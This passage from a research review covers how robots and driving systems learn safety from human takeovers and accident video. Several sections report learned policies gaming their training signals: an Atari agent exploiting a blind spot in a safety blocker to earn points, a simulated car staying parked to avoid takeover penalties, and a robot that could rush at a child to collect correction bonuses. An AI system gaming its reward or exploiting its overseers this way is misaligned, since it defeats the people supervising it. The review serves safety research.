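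In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues counted harm directly, but only in Atari games. They defined certain events as catastrophes, such as the paddle in Pong entering a zone at the bottom of the screen. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. The team then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions and permanently replace the person.

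There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the character could die in more varied ways, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of that Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the learning program found a corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't recognize an approaching death. Dying there let the program replay an easy level for more points.

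Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophes heavily without blocking them, but the catastrophes never stopped. In Pong, the probability that a trained policy would choose a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. They attribute this to the policy no longer seeing examples of catastrophes once it avoids them, and then forgetting what it learned as training continues. As takeovers become rare, a robot that learns from penalized takeovers could forget in the same way.

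They estimated the human labour with the formula

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four hours. After the policy had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Starting with such a careful policy would have taken 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimated at least a year.

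Collecting examples for a home robot would take much longer. At the earlier assumed rate of one dangerous moment per 10,000 hours, a person would have to watch for 1.2 million hours, or 600 working years, to collect 120 examples. A child in a living room is also harder to recognize than a zone on a screen, so 120 examples would probably not be enough.

Saunders and colleagues suggest calling the supervisor only when the robot nears danger or something unfamiliar. This works only if the system that calls the supervisor never misses a new hazard. They also propose using a policy that seeks out catastrophes, perhaps after training in simulation, so that the supervisor sees many of them quickly. With a physical robot, that would mean letting it try to spill tea on people while the supervisor blocked every attempt.

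## How reliable takeovers are as safety labels

A takeover is a useful safety label only if supervisors take over when there is danger and not otherwise. But people differ in when they step in and how well they correct the robot. They also react late, and they often intervene when nobody is at risk.

### Corrections of mixed quality

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with teleoperation, as each supervised a simulated robot arm learning three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

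To judge the corrections, the team trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to work out how many steps remained to the goal after any action. By this measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The lower figure is barely better than chance. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

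Some of the disagreement was about method. A person may grasp an object from the left when the robot has been learning to grasp it from the right, and either grasp can succeed. A policy that copies such corrections may learn an unhelpful mixture of the two.

The team also found that people usually took over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. In recordings kept aside for testing, a rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions. However, only 17.5% of the moments flagged by the stalled-progress rule were real interventions, so much of the timing remains unexplained.

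The participants had been asked to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the finding partly reflects their instructions. Nobody could be hurt in the simulation. A supervisor who saw a child run towards a mug would take over even if the delivery was going well, and the stalled-progress rule would miss that takeover. The study provides good evidence about takeovers that help a struggling robot, but little about takeovers made out of fear of harm.

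### Two critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a correction should be a hint about what to try, not an example to copy exactly. Their method gives a bonus $b$ to every step under human control and trains two critics:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t+b\,I_t+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

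Here $I_t$ is 1 if a person is in control and 0 otherwise. The policy learns to prefer actions with high $Q_{\text{opt}}$ values and, to a small extent, to copy the corrections. Both critics estimate future value with $Q_{\text{task}}$, which contains no bonus, so the bonus doesn't spread to the steps before the takeover.

Suppose a single critic served both purposes, with $b = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 for delivering the tea. Over a two-second correction at ten steps a second, the bonuses would add up to about 1.8 points. Once the policy had learned to copy the correction, the critic could assign a higher value to rushing at the child, which triggers the correction, than to delivering the tea. In simulated tests, a single critic performed worse as the bonus grew, while two critics worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

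The team also used the method to improve a VLA on a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 test runs, while a method that combined copying with ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded. Training took 17 takeovers instead of 36.

The second critic makes training less sensitive to poor corrections. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer, so a clumsy correction should do little lasting harm. But the method doesn't treat a takeover as a warning or penalize whatever made it necessary. After a takeover in the living room, pulling the mug back earns a bonus, but rushing towards the child isn't penalized.

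### Hesitation after a takeover

Corrections can be even worse on a humanoid robot, because the operator must control a whole body and two dexterous hands. *ROVE* (2026) describes a system in which an operator wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment tries to match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators may then hesitate, pull a hand back or spend time adjusting. The system therefore splits each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. It adds a penalty equal to 500 ordinary time steps at the end of the adaptation stage, so the hesitation counts as part of the failure.

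The critic in *ROVE* also skews its estimates towards the better outcomes in the data. Suppose half the recordings from some position lead to a loss of 100 points and half to no loss. An ordinary critic would estimate −50. If training penalizes estimates that are too low nine times as heavily as estimates that are too high, the estimate is −10.

This makes sense when the operator's skill caused the difference, because the policy can learn the better recovery. But if the child turned away by chance in half the recordings, the critic would underestimate the danger by a factor of five.

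*ROVE* was tested on wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. Copying the corrections, as in HG-DAgger, made the policy worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often became hesitant itself. With *ROVE*, success rose over three rounds of training from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% on the toaster. The experiment measured task success, not harm, but it shows that poor corrections can damage a policy.

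### Late takeovers

Suppose the arm carries the tea at 0.5 metres per second, and the supervisor needs 0.8 seconds to take control after noticing the danger. The mug travels 0.4 metres in that time. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, the log contains eight decisions that look approved although she had already rejected them.

The child is moving too. If she runs towards the mug at 2 metres per second, the gap closes by 2 metres during the delay. A takeover recorded at 40 centimetres would then reflect the supervisor's judgement when the child was 2.4 metres away. A robot whose policy learned that danger begins at 40 centimetres would get much too close.

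Reaction time is only one cause of delay. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) points out that supervisors get distracted, and that small errors may become visible only after they add up. People may also wait longer as the policy improves, because they trust it to recover. In the paper's simulated driving experiments, the human supervisor sometimes waited to see whether the car would correct itself and then took over too late to prevent a crash. Because the delay varies, developers can't fix the labels by shifting them all earlier by the same amount.

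To show that delay itself hurts performance, the team trained a simulated humanoid to copy corrections from a software supervisor, using three datasets of the same size but with different average delays. The robot scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

Zhu and colleagues propose asking supervisors how late they were, on a four-point scale:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake.
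2. It had made a serious mistake, for example one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It was about to crash.
4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor could no longer prevent a crash.

The training program uses these answers to compare short stretches of driving. If a stretch led to a level 2 takeover, it was presumably worse than one that a supervisor at level 1 or 2 allowed to continue. It can't be compared with a stretch that continued under a supervisor at level 3, who might have tolerated equally bad driving. From many such pairs, the program learns a cost for each action. With $C_i$ as the total cost of stretch $i$, the estimated probability that stretch $i$ is worse than stretch $j$ is

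$$P(i \text{ worse than } j)=\frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

The policy then learns to copy the supervisor's corrections and to keep the cost low everywhere else, so it can learn to avoid early mistakes that nobody corrected at the time.

The table shows the share of simulated test drives that ended in a crash, off the road, or on the wrong side of it. The middle column shows results for an older method that labels the moments just before a takeover as bad and those well before it as good.

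| Driving task | Copying corrections | Marking the moments before a takeover | Using the delay labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Left turn at a junction | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The improvement was large on the highway, where the team had collected more than 2,200 takeovers, and small at the junction. The older method probably failed on the highway because late takeovers led it to mark early mistakes as good driving.

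The delay labels had to be fairly accurate. When the team replaced the supervisor's answers with the level of delay they had asked for in advance, the share of highway drives that ended badly rose from 34% to 58%. The program also needed a second source of costs besides the comparisons, which it got by adding random errors to the supervisor's actions and treating larger errors as more costly. Without this second source, 99% of highway drives ended badly.

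### Moving the correction earlier

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) corrected for drivers' delay without questioning them. They used 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. For moments shortly before each takeover, their program generated versions of the driver's correction that began 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier, along with variations on the car's own plans.

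A separate network scored these alternatives. If one scored clearly higher than the path the car had taken, it replaced that path as the example to copy. This happened for about a third of the examples from the six seconds before a takeover.

The team tested the resulting policies in 587 difficult scenes they had reconstructed from other takeover recordings. A drive succeeded if it passed automated checks, including checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and curbs.

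| Policy | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 70.9% |
| Trained to copy the recorded driving | 75.3% |
| Trained on the selectively revised examples | 81.6% |

In one scene, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The original policy braked too weakly and hit the pedestrian, while the revised one braked earlier and harder and stopped in time.

In a separate comparison, allowing longer shifts raised success from 75.3% with only the half-second shift to 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.5% with all five. A delay of two seconds or more is longer than most reflexes, so the drivers may have hesitated. However, braking earlier could also help when the driver had reacted promptly.

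Shifting every correction would have been a mistake, because some turns took the path off the road when they were made a few metres earlier. When the team replaced every example for which any alternative scored higher, 78% of the examples changed and success was two percentage points lower than with the selective method.

A home robot would have this problem more often. If a supervisor keeps tea from spilling by tilting a tipping mug back, the same movement half a second earlier would tilt an upright mug and spill the tea. Shifting the correction earlier is more plausible for simple protective actions, such as stopping or backing away.

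### How many takeovers mark danger

Suppose we cut a robot's log into ten-second segments, and one segment in 1,000 is dangerous. The supervisor takes over in 90% of the dangerous segments and 2% of the safe ones. The probability that a takeover marks real danger is

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{takeover})=\frac{0.9\times 0.001}{0.9\times 0.001+0.02\times 0.999}\approx 0.043$$

In 100,000 segments, the supervisor takes over 2,088 times, and 90 of those takeovers (4.3%) are in dangerous segments. If she caught all 100 dangerous segments, that share would rise only to 4.8%. If she instead cut her unnecessary takeovers to 0.2% of safe segments, it would rise to 31%. But a supervisor responsible for a child's safety should not wait until she is certain of danger before taking over.

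One dangerous segment in 1,000 is about one every three hours, which makes this robot very dangerous. If it instead had one dangerous moment per 10,000 hours, the rate assumed earlier, only about one takeover in 80,000 would mark danger. The labels become less informative as the robot gets safer, unless unnecessary takeovers become rarer just as quickly.

The simplest remedy is to have someone check the takeovers afterwards. Reviewing 2,088 clips at two minutes each would take about 70 hours and cost roughly $2,100 at the $30 an hour assumed earlier. That is cheap, but a reviewer may not be able to tell from a video why the supervisor took over.

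### The reasons for taking over

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked Porsche employees to say aloud why they intervened as they commuted for a week in cars that controlled their own speed but not their steering. The final dataset has 17 drivers and 3,335 interventions over 4,334 kilometres, with an intervention about every 1.7 minutes. Interventions include changes to the set speed as well as use of the pedals.

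With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions were a matter of personal preference. Another 27.7% dealt with traffic situations that the system wasn't designed to handle, and 12.3% corrected errors in its map or sensor data. The rest were accidental, unexplained or due to other causes.

Many of the drivers wanted the car to be less cautious. The most common preference was for a different speed on a straight road. In about 85% of those cases the driver went faster, usually by setting a speed slightly above the legal limit. A training program that treated every intervention as a sign of danger would penalize the car for obeying the speed limit.

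Other interventions clearly mattered for safety. Braking for red lights or to give way made up about a fifth of the total. Without the spoken reasons, these would have counted the same as interventions made out of impatience.

Individual habits also affected the data. Six drivers accounted for over 80% of the cases in which someone braked for a lower speed limit later than the system would have, and two drivers never set the speed above the limit. Different routes may explain some of this variation, but a policy trained on pooled takeovers would still mostly reflect the preferences of the drivers who intervened most.

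Takeovers by professional safety drivers are more closely related to risk. Hans and Adamy (*Learning from Disengagements*, 2025) studied cars driven remotely in Las Vegas with a safety driver inside. The policy here was a human trainee. Over 14,292 kilometres, the safety drivers corrected 25 trainees 183 times, or about once every 78 kilometres.

The researchers reviewed video and attributed 38% of these interventions to impatience or late reactions around other road users and obstacles, 22% to leaving the lane, 19% to braking late for signs, and 8% to lights turning red. They had already excluded interventions that weren't the trainee's fault, so the data can't show how often safety drivers intervened unnecessarily. The safety drivers were also told to take over for traffic violations and departures from an announced plan, even when no one was in danger.

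Even takeovers from the same source can have different causes. In the logs that Ren and colleagues used, 36% of the problems concerned navigation, such as failing to follow the route into a right turn, and 22% concerned avoiding obstacles. A supervisor could record the reason for each takeover by pressing one button for danger and another for help, but she might not have time to choose until the danger had passed.

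### Robots that stand still or seek takeovers

In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car from a human supervisor's takeovers, without a reward for driving well. In one experiment, they penalized each takeover by a fixed amount of 1, and the car learned to stay where it started. With this penalty, it completed 2% of its test drives, compared with 85% for the full method.

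The stationary car looked better by the count of safety violations, with 0.44 per drive compared with 0.76 for the full method. Huang and colleagues suggest that badly timed takeovers taught the car to stay still. If a supervisor sometimes interrupts good driving but never interrupts a parked car, staying parked is the surest way to avoid the penalty for a takeover.

In their full method, the cost depends on how much the supervisor and the car disagreed. If a nervous supervisor takes the wheel and then drives much as the car would have, the cost is small. The method measures disagreement by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two actions but not their size, so gentle braking and emergency braking in a straight line would count as complete agreement.

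In another experiment, the team removed the part of the method that discourages takeovers. The car then tended to drive straight at the edge of the road. The team attributes this to the car learning to exploit the supervisor's readiness to rescue it, which inflated its estimates of how well it was doing. The separate critics in *Q-OIL* are meant to prevent the same problem.

These results come from one simulator, and the paper gives no range over repeated trials for either experiment. They still raise a problem for any method that applies the same penalty to every takeover. The penalty encourages the robot to keep moving if people usually step in because it has stalled, as in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, but to stop if they usually step in because they are frightened. A home robot would get both kinds of takeover, so its training data would need to include the reason for each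 one to show which behavior to encourage.

### Missed dangers and unknown outcomes

In the example with 100,000 segments, the supervisor missed ten dangerous ones, which are among the 97,912 segments in which she didn't take over. A reviewer would need to watch about 25,000 of these segments, chosen at random, or 70 hours of recordings, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one dangerous segment.

Ten errors are few among so many segments, but they are unlikely to be a random sample of dangers. Supervisors will tend to miss hazards that are hard to see or unexpected, such as the tea-bag string, and a reviewer could easily miss them too. If training treats every uninterrupted action as safe, the model will learn that these hazards are harmless.

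A takeover also prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. If the supervisor pulls the mug away and the child runs past unharmed, the log is the same whether she prevented a scald or interrupted a safe delivery. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they could identify the trainees' mistakes but couldn't determine whether any would have led to a dangerous situation.

A developer could find out whether a takeover was needed by sometimes preventing the supervisor from acting, but only in tests with cold water and a dummy in place of the child. For real takeovers, the developer could instead reconstruct the scene in a simulator and let the policy continue. However, in the reconstructed driving scenes Ren and colleagues used, the surrounding traffic followed its recorded path regardless of what the car did. A child reconstructed the same way wouldn't react to the robot either.

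## Learning hazards from video of human accidents and mistakes

Video of human accidents shows harm that is missing from the record of a takeover, which may have prevented the accident. Learning from this video also creates no new physical risk to anyone. If someone has filmed a toddler pulling the string of a tea bag, a developer could learn about that hazard before any robot carries tea.

### What the collections contain

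The best-documented accident videos come from cars. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) presents 1,500 clips of about 40 seconds each from Nexar's dashcams. Half show normal driving, 400 contain a collision and 350 a near miss. The cameras save a clip when the car brakes or accelerates suddenly, and annotators went through hundreds of thousands of clips to find these.

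*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nexar's own training set has since grown to 178,500 labelled videos. An earlier model scored millions of unlabelled drives, and people checked the clips it rated as risky. Even so, only about 24,000 of the videos are positive examples.

Other video datasets cover human mistakes outside driving. Oops! (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2020) has about 20,000 clips from "fail" compilations on YouTube, with labels for the moment when an action stops going as intended. EpicFail is an older collection of 3,000 clips.

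Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks start from written injury records instead. The first version appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). For ASIMOV-2.0, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used reports from about 100 American emergency departments, which record some 500,000 injuries a year. In one report, a three-year-old put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

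AI models turned such injury reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, which people then labelled. The videos are synthetic, although real injuries inspired them. Raters removed clips that broke the laws of physics, but a clip can look plausible and still show the wrong amount of splashing. A separate set of 164 images tests whether a model stays within a robot's physical limits, such as the weight it can lift.

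Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a later version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, it tests whether an AI agent controlling a robot refuses forbidden tasks, triggers a protective stop when a person comes too close, and asks for help when uncertain.

### From a clip to a lesson

Suppose a clip shows a father dropping a mug of tea as his daughter runs past. A developer first has to decide whether the danger began when the girl entered the room, when the father looked away, or when the mug tipped. If the clip starts after he filled the mug to the brim, it omits the earliest mistake.

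Dashcam datasets also differ in where they mark the start of a hazard. DADA-2000 marks it when the other vehicle appears, while DoTA marks it when the accident looks inevitable. Moura and colleagues asked ten annotators for the earliest moment at which an attentive person could recognize the danger, and used the second-latest answer. On average, that moment came 1.6 seconds before the event, enough time for a child running at 2 metres per second to cover 3.2 metres.

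Next, someone has to infer the cause. CTA, one of the dashcam collections compared in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026), marks one interval for the cause and another for the effect. But the father may have dropped the mug because he tripped, the handle was wet, or the mug burned his fingers, and all three could look the same without a record of force, touch, temperature or intent. Each cause calls for different precautions, and heat wouldn't make a metal gripper let go.

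The camera also makes distances and speeds uncertain. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) trained a model to estimate a car's speed from one forward camera. On recordings from a camera unlike those in its training data, its estimates were about three quarters of the true speed. Ten examples with known speeds corrected most of the error, but strangers' home videos don't come with such examples.

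### Mapping a human body to a robot's

The father's movements are also a poor guide to the robot's. He has two legs, soft hands and a sense of balance, while the robot may have wheels, a rigid gripper and an arm whose elbow swings where his would not. A rug that trips him might jam one of the robot's wheels. He might save the mug by twisting his wrist farther than the robot's can turn.

SafeMimic, a 2025 system by Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, handles this mismatch by checking the robot's own actions. It works from a single video of a person doing a household task:

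1. The program splits the video into steps, and works out what changed in each and how the person moved.
2. It converts those movements to the robot's point of view and generates candidate actions close to them.
3. Several networks trained in simulation estimate whether each candidate would be unsafe, before the robot moves.
4. If no safe action remains, the robot backs up and tries a different path or grip.

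The robot also stores what worked, so it needs less trial and error next time. But the video shows a person succeeding at the task, and SafeMimic learns what is dangerous from the simulator. The check would miss a hazard that the simulator lacks, such as the tea-bag string. A video of an accident could show developers which hazards to add to the simulator.

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, presented at a 2026 robotics conference, suggests that descriptions of what people do may be more useful for training robots than their movements. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies on mixtures of data from about 4,000 hours of recordings, including 2,271 hours of human video. They tested the policies in 58,000 simulated runs and 2,835 real ones.

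The policies learned from human video in two ways. In the first, a program compressed the movement between video frames into short codes, called latent actions, and the policies learned to predict these codes. This helped when there was little robot data, but the benefit disappeared when robot data was plentiful. In the second, a model described the movements in words, and the policies learned to generate the descriptions. This improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, in changed surroundings, and in following instructions, but didn't significantly improve performance on tasks the policies had already practised.

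The team measured success and task completion, not safety, and the videos showed mostly everyday activity, so the results don't show whether a robot that learned from descriptions of scalds would cause fewer of them. They do suggest that captions such as "the girl pulls the string and the mug tips over" are worth trying. The team notes that it used only coarse representations of human motion, so detailed hand tracking might make the movements more useful.

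A robot can avoid an accident without copying the person who had it. A rule about the distance between the mug and the girl applies whether a hand or a gripper holds the mug. The problem of mapping human movements onto a robot's body matters more when the robot has to work out how to respond.

### A cost, a warning or a refusal

The last step is to use the clip to change the robot's behaviour. Training the robot to copy what the person did is a bad choice, as it is with recorded robot crashes. For example, the planner in BADAS-3.0 proposes six paths for the car and ranks them by how likely each is to match what the driver did, giving drivers who crashed the same weight as drivers who braked.

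Goldshmidt and colleagues therefore trained a second ranking, the "safety selector". They reconstructed the paths of the car and all other road users in about 9,100 clips, then checked which of the six proposed paths would have hit somebody. If $\tau$ is the driver's path and $\hat{\tau}_k$ is proposal $k$, the correct answer is

$$k^\star=\arg\min_{k\,\in\,\text{safe}}\lVert\hat{\tau}_k-\tau\rVert$$

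where "safe" is the set of proposals without a collision. This acts like an unlimited cost on collisions. For the tea, a developer would need the positions of the mug and the girl throughout the clip, and a way to predict where the liquid would land.

A warning needs less information. In *Beyond the Beep*, the Nexar team fine-tuned a vision-language model on single frames from dangerous moments, each with a short explanation and a driver command of two to four words. Fine-tuning raised the share of commands that exactly matched the human label from 12.2% to 43.6%. This probably understates the model's accuracy, since a different wording of the same command counts as wrong.

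For refusals, the first ASIMOV paper used AI models to generate and summarize written rules from examples of undesirable situations. A rule against handing hot drinks to children requires no measurements, but it wouldn't help if a child ran into the robot's arm.

### Recognizing danger after training on the web

Accident video would add little if large general models had already learned these hazards from the web. Jindal and colleagues' tests on written scenarios suggest that they have. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy when choosing the most likely injury from four options.

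The models did worse on video, with accuracy gaps of 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, but only a modest gap for Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because the team also used it to generate the benchmark. Models were also less accurate at judging how an action affects the risk, and the best scored 74%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Dashcam clips provide a harder test because the model sees only the seconds before the event. The usual score is average precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous clips that get an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold step by step gives a series of values $P_n$ and $R_n$, and

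$$\text{AP}=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

The Nexar score averages this over clips that stop 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds before the event. Half the test clips are dangerous, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Model | Without training on Nexar clips | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.538 | 0.706 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, a smaller model for physical reasoning | 0.694 | 0.889 |
| BADAS-3.0 | – | 0.949 |

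Off-the-shelf Gemini did little better than guessing. BADAS's developers ran that comparison and may have put more work into their own model, but a separate experiment in *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It started from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on general video. With that network kept fixed and only a small network trained on top of it, the score was 0.707. Retraining the whole network on dashcam clips raised the score to 0.928.

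Unlabelled video was still very useful. In *Beyond the Beep*, a small model trained only on labelled clips had an average precision of 0.693 on a test of rare hazards. Pretraining the model on 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos before the same labelled training raised this to 0.974. So a model can learn to recognize danger partly from ordinary video, provided the video resembles what its camera will record in use. A home robot would probably need many hours of video filmed from the height and angle of its own camera.

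### Acting on the danger in time

A robot that recognizes danger also has to know when to act. Jindal and colleagues asked models for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for the running child to cover 1.5 metres. Its answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos.

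Goldshmidt and colleagues tested action more directly with BADAS-3.0. They cut real dashcam clips just before the driver's last chance to avoid the event and asked planning models for a path. They paired each with an earlier stretch of the same video, before the hazard was visible. To pass, a planner had to avoid the collision in the first clip and not brake hard or swerve needlessly in the second. The table covers 89 pairs:

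| Plan | Pairs passed | Needless braking or swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Always brake hard | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Best planner from another developer | 18.2% | 9.7% |
| BADAS-3.0, choosing the likeliest human path | 20.2% | 13.5% |
| BADAS-3.0 with the safety selector | 39.3% | 13.5% |
| What the driver actually did | 44.9% | 0% |

Always braking would have avoided 98 of the 100 incidents in the full set, so a safety test also needs uneventful clips. The selector nearly doubled the pass rate without changing the six proposed paths. The model had often already generated a safe path but ranked a dangerous one above it.

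The model that scored 0.949 at recognizing danger failed most of the tests of how it responded. The two results measure different things, and the response tests were demanding because planning started at the driver's last chance to act. Other road users also followed their recorded paths regardless of the plan. Still, the results are good evidence that a high recognition score doesn't guarantee a safe response. Some errors came from the missing measurements discussed above. For example, seven of the planner's 12 needless reactions happened because it underestimated the car's speed.

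Household tests showed a similar gap in planning and refusal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, in which models controlling a simulated robot rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In another benchmark, AGENTSAFE, even models that were good at perceiving hazards almost never refused. In a third, IS-Bench, asking models to reason about safety helped, but they completed fewer tasks. In tests by Tian and colleagues, web-trained reward models also gave high scores to a visible collision.

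### Which accidents get published

People upload the accidents that others will watch. Let $p_i$ be the share of all accidents that are of type $i$, and $s_i$ the probability that somebody films and publishes one. The share of type $i$ among published videos is

$$p_i^{\text{video}}=\frac{p_i\,s_i}{\sum_j p_j\,s_j}$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 accidents with tea are small spills and 100 are dramatic falls. If people post videos of 1% of the spills and 30% of the falls, there will be 9 videos of spills and 30 of falls. Falls would then make up 77% of the videos but only 10% of the accidents, and a robot trained on the videos would overestimate the risk of tripping on a rug relative to that of spilling a full mug.

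A developer who knew the publication rates could correct this by giving each spill 30 times the weight of a fall. Hospital records could help estimate those rates, although people rarely go to an emergency department for minor burns. As with importance sampling, weighting cannot make up for a type of accident that nobody films.

Dashcam footage doesn't depend on what people choose to upload, but it has other biases. A Nexar camera may save nothing if a driver passes close to a cyclist without braking. Moura and colleagues also left out events involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles and animals, as well as impacts from the side or rear. The public clips therefore contain no labelled example of a car hitting a child. Nexar's later test of 888 clips covers several of these groups. Animals were still the hardest group, and the model gave early warnings for 78.9% of events involving them,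 up from 66.1% before the training set grew. An old model used to find new clips may also miss hazards it doesn't recognize, so the team searched separately by weather, location and type of object.

Many of the accidents in older dashcam datasets didn't involve the car that was filming. The 2025 BADAS paper reports that the share was 92% in DAD, 40.5% in DADA-2000 and 43.8% in DoTA. A model trained on such clips may raise an alarm about a crash two lanes away. Similarly, a bystander's video of a scald shows the accident from across the room rather than from the viewpoint of the person or robot holding the mug.

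### The people in the clips

Drivers who install a dashcam can agree to share their recordings, but the people they film usually have no say. Nexar blurred faces and licence plates, removed the sound, and left out videos that began or ended within 100 metres or two minutes of the start or end of a trip, because these might reveal someone's home. These steps make people harder to identify, but they don't amount to consent. They also remove safety information, including facial cues that a pedestrian has noticed the car and the sound of shouts and horns.

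Home videos are more personal, and a toddler who gets scalded on camera can't consent to being in a training set. Her parents may have posted the clip for friends and later regret it. Some datasets contain only links to videos, so future users can't get a video once it is deleted. A3D, a set of 1,500 accident clips from YouTube, has already lost some this way. Deletion gives uploaders some control, but it prevents other researchers from repeating an experiment, and it doesn't remove what existing models have learned from the video.

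Generated videos like those in ASIMOV-2.0 do not require filming anyone, but they lack the physical evidence of a real accident, such as how far the tea splashed and how quickly the child pulled away.

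## Experiments that combine or compare simulated and real data

Most developers use both simulated and real data, but they disagree about which should do most of the work.

### The argument over substitutes for real data

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued against substitutes for real robot data in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*. He compares surrogate data, such as simulation, to a spork, which is both a poor spoon and a poor fork. He argues that such data help only where they overlap with reality, and he expects the useful overlap to shrink as models get better at distinguishing the two. For example, a strong model might detect that simulated tea gives off no steam. It could then learn to move one way without steam and another way with it, in which case a million simulated deliveries would teach it little about real ones. A developer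 could hide the steam from the model, but that would also remove a sign that the tea is hot.

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that the internet data behind large vision-language models, converted into time, come to roughly 100,000 years. In the talk *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, he proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that are good enough to sell, then letting them collect data while they work. Better data would improve the robots, and more customers would buy them. He is arguing against more optimistic forecasts that humanoid robots will work as butlers or surgeons within a few years. The Robot Report names Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang among those who expect this.

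The 1,000-robot fleet from the earlier examples would need 300 years to record 100,000 years of data, and a million robots would need about 110 days. At the assumed rate of one dangerous moment per 10,000 hours, either fleet would record about 88,000 dangerous moments. That would be plenty of safety data, but each of those moments would have put people in danger.

In *Towards the Era of Post-Training for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that more driving data can make the safety problem worse, because each extra hour of uneventful motorway driving makes the few dangerous seconds a smaller share of the data. They argue that developers should simulate dangerous moments when real driving doesn't supply enough of them.

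This argument is stronger for safety than for robot skills in general. A developer can collect real data on folding towels by having robots fold them, but real data on scalds can come only from accidents or near misses. Levine's objection still applies if the model learns to be careful only around simulated children. Proponents of all three positions have commercial ties. Levine's company trains policies on real robots, Goldberg is chief scientist of two robotics companies, and Li's team includes engineers from Huawei, whose driving system the team improved.

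### Adding simulated practice to real demonstrations

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, tested a combination of simulated and real data on a physical robot arm. They used two VLAs, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and four tasks: putting an object in a bowl, pushing a cube of a named colour, opening a drawer, and closing a drawer.

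For each task, people recorded 20 to 50 real demonstrations. A program replayed these in a simulator and generated 1,000 simulated ones from them. Each policy first learned to copy a mixture of both kinds. It then practised in the simulator by reinforcement learning, while training continued to pull it towards the real demonstrations. The quantity it lowered in this second stage was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}})$$

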